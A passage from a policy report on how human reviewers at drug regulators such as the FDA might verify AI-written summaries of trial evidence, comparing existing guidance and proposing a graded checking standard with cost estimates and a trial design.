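- what the authors used it for
- why it was suitable, with evidence of how well it performs
- any financial or other interest the authors have in it
- its limitations and how they might affect the review

Where practical, authors should also publish their prompts and the AI's output, and describe how they verified it.

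The position is less specific about checking. Human oversight in it largely means deciding carefully whether to use a tool, by weighing the time saved against the harm errors could do. AI may sometimes improve a review. For example, one person screening abstracts alone wrongly excludes an estimated 13% of relevant studies, and Flemyng and colleagues suggest that using AI as a second screener could reduce that risk. But they set no minimum number of extracted figures that a person must check. Authors who checked ten figures out of 400 and disclosed it would have met the reporting requirement, though readers could then judge whether ten was enough.

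### RAISE

The joint position builds on recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). Thomas (2025) says in *Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE)* that they began because people kept asking him and his colleagues which AI tools to use, and the group found too little evidence to answer. RAISE now consists of three advisory papers: one with recommendations for everyone from review authors to software developers, one on building and testing tools, and one on choosing and using them.

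*Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, an April 2026 presentation by Thomas and Hair, distinguishes validation from verification. Review authors validate a tool by testing whether it works well enough for their review, and verify its output by checking whether it is correct. Thomas and Hair call for validation when AI screens studies, rates their quality or extracts data, and for human verification when it helps to formulate the question, translate a search or draft text.

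A regulatory summary contains extracted data and drafted text, so it would need both kinds of check. Validation alone is not enough for the important figures, because a tool that extracted 98% of a test set correctly could still swap the liver injury counts for drug X and placebo.

How well a tool must perform is still unsettled. Thomas and Hair point to the protocol for CESAR, a Cochrane study that will evaluate automated and semi-automated methods within reviews. They also presented a new version of the disclosure template from the joint position. Authors now have to state the degree of human oversight, including any steps they took to review, verify or override the output.

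Thomas and Hair were addressing a committee that is updating the main American standards for systematic reviews, which date from 2011. The project, the National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care*, covers the "appropriate use and human oversight of AI", among other subjects. They proposed four expectations for the new standards: authors are responsible for their reviews, can show that AI has not weakened the methods, report its use fully, and keep it under human oversight. The committee also scheduled a session on validating AI tools, with Gerald Gartlehner as a speaker, in the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026). No final report seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Its standards will be advisory, though funders could make them a condition of grants.

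### Who must check, and how

Almost all the documents that deal with AI call for human involvement, but none seems to specify which claims in a summary a person must check against the source, or how many errors are too many.

| Document | Force | Who checks | How | What to record | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Procedure Act and FDA record rules | Law | The agency, through reviewers who sign their work | No method, but the reasons must fit the evidence | The basis for the decision | Reviews of newly approved drugs; no explicit duty to mention AI |
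| FDA statements on Elsa | Public assurance | Agency experts | They "verify"; no public method | Not stated | Not stated |
| Office of Management and Budget, high-impact AI | Policy | Trained users, plus an independent reviewer of the impact assessment | Testing and monitoring; no method for a single output | Impact assessment, risk acceptance and waivers | Yearly inventory, with summaries of exemptions and waivers |
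| Office of Management and Budget, other generative AI | Policy | Each agency decides | "Adequate" safeguards; no method | Each agency decides | Yearly inventory |
| EMA principles for staff | Advice | The person using the LLM | Cross-check the output; no set procedure | Each agency decides | Each agency decides |
| Joint EMA and FDA principles | Advice, mainly for companies | The company | Testing in proportion to risk | Data sources and processing | Clear information for users |
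| NICE position | Advice for those submitting evidence | The submitting organization | An informed person stays involved; no set procedure | The method and the reasons for choosing it | Use of AI, to NICE |
| Joint position by Flemyng and colleagues | Policy for the four organizations' authors | Review authors | Show that rigor has not suffered; no minimum number of checks | Tool, version, date, purpose and evidence of performance | AI that makes or suggests judgments, in the published review |
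| RAISE, as presented by Thomas and Hair | Advice | Review authors | Validate extraction and verify drafted text; no agreed threshold | Validation, verification and any overrides | Full use of AI, including the degree of human oversight |

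## What standards should apply before an AI summary informs an approval

A reviewer could follow every AI document in that table and still recommend drug X without opening the liver table. To close this gap, an agency could choose among five standards, and each has people who support it or a close version of it. The objections and replies below are original to this report unless attributed to someone. The graded standard, its cost estimate and the proposed trial are also original, and no agency has adopted them.

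### Rely on the reviewer's responsibility

Reviewers already sign their work and are responsible for it, whatever tools they used. This rule covers every source of error, including the company's own summaries, and lets the person who knows the file best decide what to check. It also avoids having to define an AI summary, which is getting harder now that Elsa drafts documents and draws charts.

The FDA takes a similar position, which the lawyer Wagner describes in *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* as a "human in the lead" approach. The Australian Department of Health's *Artificial intelligence (AI) transparency statement* similarly allows staff to use AI to summarize information for decision makers, but they must be able to explain and justify the resulting advice as their own.

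A signature can matter. Several senior FDA employees declined to sign off on approvals under a voucher program that promised reviews in one to two months, according to *House lawmaker raises new concerns over FDA's ultra-fast drug review program*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 590 The Answer.

But people can refuse to sign only over problems they know about. A reviewer who has read a fluent summary of drug X that omits the liver injuries has no reason to object. Adam Rodman, a Harvard physician, told BioSpace that having a human review everything sounds like it should work, but research suggests "it's not that easy". An FDA employee quoted in The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* said anything from Elsa is unreliable if you don't have time to double-check it.

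Giving reviewers more time would help, but they would still need to know which claims to check. A written minimum would specify this, and it would also strengthen the reviewer's position. A reviewer under pressure to finish by Friday could point to 50 critical claims that nobody had checked yet.

### Check as systematic reviewers do

Systematic reviewers have tested how well different methods of extracting and checking data work, and no other field offers an agency such a well-tested method. The joint position by Flemyng and colleagues and the RAISE recommendations come closest to this standard, though neither sets a minimum number of checks. Nobody seems to have proposed full independent dual extraction for an agency's AI summaries.

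The obvious problem is time. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* cites an average of 67 weeks and five people to complete one systematic review, but the FDA aims to finish a standard drug review in ten months, about 43 weeks.

However, much of those 67 weeks goes into finding and screening studies, which a reviewer with a fixed source set doesn't have to do. Extraction is much quicker. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, people took 36 minutes per study to extract the data by hand and 13 minutes to check a model's version. A study report for a new drug is far longer than a journal article, so an agency would still have to limit the full method to the claims that matter most. It also shouldn't expect perfection, since two independent people still got about one item in seven wrong.

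### Test every tool for every task

If a tool tends to miss tables in appendices, reviewers who each see a few of its summaries may never notice the pattern. A test on 200 summaries could reveal the pattern before anyone relies on the tool.

This standard has the widest support, partly because the FDA asks the same of companies. Hugh Harvey, who runs a British consultancy on medical AI, asked what validation the agency had done on Elsa. "The FDA expects industry to do these things, so why not them?" he wrote in a comment quoted by PharmaVoice. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* (2025) reports the same concern in the industry. Robert Califf, who led the FDA under two presidents, is enthusiastic about AI at the agency but wants evaluation "all along the way", according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*.

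Tests have to be specific to the task. An FDA reviewer told NOTUS that they had stopped using Elsa for letters that cite FDA guidance, because it made up guidance documents plausible enough that colleagues went looking for them. A small test of that task would probably have exposed the fault. General results are a poor guide because a tool's accuracy can vary from task to task. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, the tool got 84% of the data on patients' use of health care right but only 63% of the study characteristics, although other studies found study characteristics to be the easy part.

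*FDARxBench* (2026) is an example of a specific test. Its questions are about drug labels and are modeled on the FDA's assessment of generic drugs. An LLM helped write the questions, and experts checked a subset. A tool that did well on this test would still need a separate one on summaries of safety tables.

The main weakness of a test is that it measures the average performance of one version of a tool. Repeated testing can deal with new versions. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which concerns LLM judges in medicine, recommends rerunning a fixed set of cases and raising an alert if the results move more than 5% from the baseline. It also suggests a formal review if people override more than 15% of the outputs. A low override rate needs careful interpretation, because it can mean either that the tool is good or that people accept whatever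 it writes. An average also can't show whether a particular summary omits the liver injuries, so an agency would still have to check each important summary.

### Disclose AI use and let others contest it

The company that ran the trial of drug X knows the data better than anyone at the FDA. If the agency told the company that AI had summarized the trial and showed it the summary, the company could point out mistakes before the decision.

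Chew, Hauke and Snyder (2026), in *AI At The FDA*, argue that the agency should keep both the AI's output and the reviewer's reasons for relying on it in the administrative record, the file a court examines if someone challenges the decision. They advise companies to request this. They worry that a badly framed AI query could suggest a deficiency that doesn't exist, especially for products with few precedents. Dwyer, Shapiro and Cato (2025), in *5 Open Questions About FDA's AI-Assisted Review Plans*, asked whether companies would learn that a reviewer had used AI. They noted that the FDA had not disclosed how many products its pilot covered or what counted as success.

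Disclosure to the company would mostly correct errors that count against approval, because the company has a strong reason to contest an invented harm and little reason to report a missing one. Patients have the opposite interest, but they see the review only after approval and often can't sue. If only the company could comment, the remaining errors would tend to favor approval. Publishing the record afterwards would partly correct this, because independent researchers could compare it with the published trial. Some material would have to stay secret because, as Chew and colleagues point out, the prompts may contain trade secrets.

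Skeptics worry that disclosure would lead to lawsuits without making reviews more accurate. Dwyer et al. and Wagner expect AI use to come up when companies appeal unfavorable decisions. A company that lost could search the record for trivial mistakes, and responding would take up reviewers' time. Staff might also record fewer of the errors they found if they expected a lawyer to read the list. The skeptics' concern is reasonable, since no study seems to have tested whether disclosure improves accuracy.

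But AI use alone is weak grounds for overturning a decision, because courts judge the agency's reasons and generally disregard errors that made no difference. A record showing that two people had confirmed the 12 liver injuries in the study report would help the FDA defend its decision. The risk of litigation is a good reason to disclose both that AI wrote a summary and how staff checked it. A general notice discloses neither for a particular summary. For example, the Australian statement tells the public that staff may use AI for summaries, but the department keeps its register of uses internal, so outsiders cannot connect a particular use to a decision.

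### Keep AI summaries out of the main findings

If people write the main safety and efficacy findings directly from the study report and the data, an AI omission can't affect those findings, whereas the other standards all depend on someone noticing a mistake. Reviewers also keep reading the primary evidence, which matters if Athni is right that relying on AI for synthesis may erode their ability to spot errors.

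When Elsa launched, FDA employees told the news site Stat that it was fit only for administrative tasks, according to *FDA rushed out agency-wide AI tool*. Hussain, a former FDA official, argues that generative models must not encroach on scientific judgment "without explicit constraints", which leaves room for some uses. Professional Services Review, an Australian body that investigates possible inappropriate practice by doctors, rules out AI for its own decisions and limits it to internal communications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* (2025).

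A ban would also prevent reviewers from using AI to find problems they would miss on their own. *FactReview* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reviewed 36 scientific papers with or without an AI report on each paper's claims. With the report, they found an average of 9.4 issues from a reference list in 25 minutes, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes without it. Checking claims in a scientific paper isn't the same as assessing a drug, but a reviewer of drug X who refused such help might overlook a harm that the AI would have found.

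Supporters of a ban could answer that nobody can be sure reviewers will keep using AI only as an aid once a deadline approaches. If reviewers extract the critical figures and list the harms before reading the AI summary, the agency keeps most of the advantages of both a ban and AI assistance. The AI can add to the reviewers' findings but never provides the first or only account of the evidence.

### Should AI have to do better than people?

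The case for holding AI and human reviewers to the same standard is that errors in the final review harm patients, whoever made them. As with data extraction, a stricter limit for AI could also rule it out even when it is slightly better than human reviewers. Human reviewers also differ from one another. The Senate HELP Committee's *Patients and Families First* reports that companies complain of a "reviewer lottery" at the FDA, and a shared AI tool might make reviews more consistent. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a proposal by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard to oversee generative AI in medicine much like clinicians, with supervised practice and regular reassessment.

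There are also reasons to be stricter with AI summaries. A person who writes a summary has read the report and can recall it when a colleague asks about, for example, effects on the liver. Different reviewers also tend to make different mistakes, while one tool can repeat the same mistake across the agency. Suppose reviewers miss a serious harm in 2% of summaries, for various reasons, and a tool also misses one in 2%, but always when the harm is in a table with an unusual layout. The average error rates are equal, but a company that always uses that layout could have a harm missing from the summary of every drug it submits.

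Trusting a tool too much also wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's model of checking, someone who believes a tool is ten times more reliable than it is loses nearly five times as much time, with missed errors counted as lost time, as someone who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is.

It is probably fairest to set the same limit on errors in the finished review whether a person or an AI wrote the summary, but to require more evidence before trusting the AI, because its pattern of mistakes is less familiar and changes with each model. An agency that accepts this should also check the critical figures in summaries written by people. If two people must confirm an AI's count of liver injuries, it is hard to see why one physician's count should go unchecked, since a tired physician can also miscount.

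### Does strict checking delay useful medicines?

Delay is a serious problem. Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews* reports that Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then senior FDA officials, wanted AI to make a first pass through applications that can exceed 500,000 pages. The Senate HELP Committee also criticizes unnecessary bottlenecks. The drug industry's trade group told NOTUS that it wants timely reviews, but with human oversight.

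A rough calculation for drug X shows when it is worth delaying approval to check a summary. Suppose 100,000 people would take the drug in its first year. It would keep about 2,000 of them out of hospital, or about 5.5 a day, but cause about 450 extra serious liver injuries. Suppose also that a label warning with regular blood tests would prevent half of these injuries. If the FDA left out the warning for a year, 225 people would be injured unnecessarily. If we treat a hospital admission and a liver injury as equally bad, a day's delay for checking is worthwhile when it has at least a 2.4% chance of preventing that omission (5.5 divided by 225). Spending that day on the safety tables could easily meet this threshold, but spending it confirming the addresses of trial sites would not.

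Checking also may not delay the decision. Dwyer and colleagues doubt that AI will bring faster approvals because the FDA works toward fixed review goals. The same reasoning suggests that a few extra days of work won't usually move the date of a ten-month review, though they could in a one-month review or on a team with vacancies. Athni warns that correcting AI errors might lengthen reviews. The best protection against delay is to start checking as soon as the study report arrives and to spend little time on claims that can't affect the decision.

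### Do patient-level data make summary errors matter less?

An FDA statistician who recounts the liver injuries from the patient-level data will get 12 and 3, whatever the summary contains. A similar mistake could do more damage in Europe, where assessors have mostly lacked such data.

This protection covers only the questions that someone analyzes. A statistician who reruns the main analysis of hospital admissions won't come across the liver injuries, and a reviewer reassured by the summary may never ask for a count. The company's trial data also don't help verify summaries of background literature or of injuries reported after approval. So, as in the risk grading, only a completed recount justifies less checking.

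### A graded standard

None of the five standards is enough alone, but they cover different weaknesses. The table combines them with the checks described earlier.

| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Finding earlier reviews | Summarizing background literature | Summarizing the main trial's benefits and harms |
| Tool | Any the agency allows | Has passed a test on this task with the current model | Has passed such a test, including one for omitted harms |
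| Claims checked | Those the reviewer relies on | Every reference, every claim that the written review repeats, and a random 60 of the rest | Every decision-critical claim, every harm on the list, the wording of every benefit, and a random 60 of the rest |
| Who checks | The reviewer | The reviewer | The reviewer and a second team member |
| Independence | Reads the document itself | Reads the source instead of an AI's explanation | Both work from the study report before opening the summary or seeing each other's results |
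| Record | Documents opened | Sources, instructions, model version, checks and corrections | The same, with both people's lists and the hours spent |
| Reasons to reject | The document does not exist or does not fit | An invented reference or quotation, an error that changes a conclusion, or two wrong claims in the sample | Any of these, an omitted serious harm, or a misstated main result |

The rule against AI explanations comes from an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026). They asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from short science articles, and made 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had a second AI's explanation of the answer.

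| Support | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Relevant paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column is calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates in the paper. People with the explanation were the fastest, but they accepted most of the wrong answers. The researchers had told the second AI to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might lead people to accept fewer wrong ones. For answers that combined several facts, people with the full article were the most accurate. A reviewer of drug X should therefore follow each pointer to the complete table and not rely on an extracted row.

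If the team's statistician has counted the harms from the patient-level data, that count can replace the second person's work on those figures. After the decision, the agency would publish the record with its other review documents, leaving out trade secrets. Reviewers would still sign for the whole review, including any claims nobody sampled.

### What it would cost for drug X

The summary of drug X has 400 claims, 80 of them decision-critical. The time per lookup is the most uncertain number. Irons and colleagues found an average of 46 seconds, but that is probably too low for a study report, because the articles in their experiment were short and the average covers only correct judgments. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 participants reached an average of six verdicts on claims in data-heavy articles in 24 minutes, or about four minutes each, including the time they spent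 choosing claims. Two minutes seems a reasonable estimate for a lookup with a pointer to the right table.

The table also assumes that the reviewer takes three hours to list the harms and extract the critical figures, that the second person needs two hours to do this for the safety tables, and that the summary passes the first time.

| Step | One minute per lookup | Two minutes | Four minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
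| Reviewer lists harms and extracts critical figures | 3 h | 3 h | 3 h |
| Second person lists harms from the safety tables | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| Reviewer looks up 140 claims | 2 h 20 min | 4 h 40 min | 9 h 20 min |
| Second person looks up the 80 critical claims | 1 h 20 min | 2 h 40 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Both settle differences, check the wording and complete the record | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| Total | 10 h 40 min | 14 h 20 min | 21 h 40 min |

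At two minutes per lookup, the work takes the reviewer about a day and the second person most of a day. If the summary fails, checking a new version takes another 220 lookups, or over seven hours.

Writing the summary by hand would take 16 hours, so the AI version seems to save less than two hours. But if the agency also has a second person check handwritten summaries, those take 22 hours and 40 minutes, and the AI version saves more than eight hours. The saving disappears if each lookup takes about five and a half minutes.

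The other uses take much less time to check. A summary of the background literature might have 30 references and 100 claims, 25 of which also appear in the written review. Looking up every reference at one minute each, then checking those 25 claims and a random 60 of the others at two minutes each, takes about three hours and 20 minutes. Opening a handful of earlier FDA reviews to confirm that they are the right ones takes perhaps ten minutes.

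### How to test the standard

These hours are worthwhile only if the extra checks catch more errors, which an agency could test with a randomized trial. It would take applications it has already decided, generate a summary of each main trial, and have a separate team plant errors, including deleted harms, swapped groups and overstated benefits. It would then randomly assign each summary to reviewers who check it as they normally do or to reviewers who follow the graded standard. A third group could write summaries by hand from the same reports. No participant should have worked on the original application.

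Lijo recommends measuring both the time the whole task takes and the errors left in the final document. Auditors should count those errors without knowing which method produced the document, and they should check every critical claim, not just the points on which two versions differ. The experiment in *FactReview* is a useful model for the timing. It measured the time from opening a paper to submitting the review, including the time people spent reading the AI's report, and nobody reviewed the same paper twice.

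The trial could be fairly small. Suppose normal checking catches 60% of planted errors and the graded standard catches 80%. If the errors were independent, the trial would need about 82 errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But errors in the same summary are not independent, because a careless checker will miss several of them. With ten errors in each summary and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the trial needs 1.9 times as many errors, which means 16 summaries per group. At 14 hours per summary, the group using the graded standard would spend about 230 hours on checking.

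Old applications have no real deadline, so the agency could follow up with a smaller study of current reviews, randomly assigning some summaries to an additional audit before the decision.

James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told BioSpace that the FDA should be open about how it evaluates its own tools, because it also evaluates other developers' tools. The agency could publish error rates for each tool, task and model version, with separate figures for invented references, wrong numbers, omitted harms and overstated benefits. It should also publish how many summaries reviewers rejected and how many planted errors they caught.

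The agency should be prepared to loosen or tighten the standard depending on the results. If the second person found almost nothing that the reviewer had missed, the agency could drop the second check and save nearly five hours per summary. If both people kept missing harms deleted from the summaries, it would be safer to have them write the safety findings without an AI summary until a better method was available.
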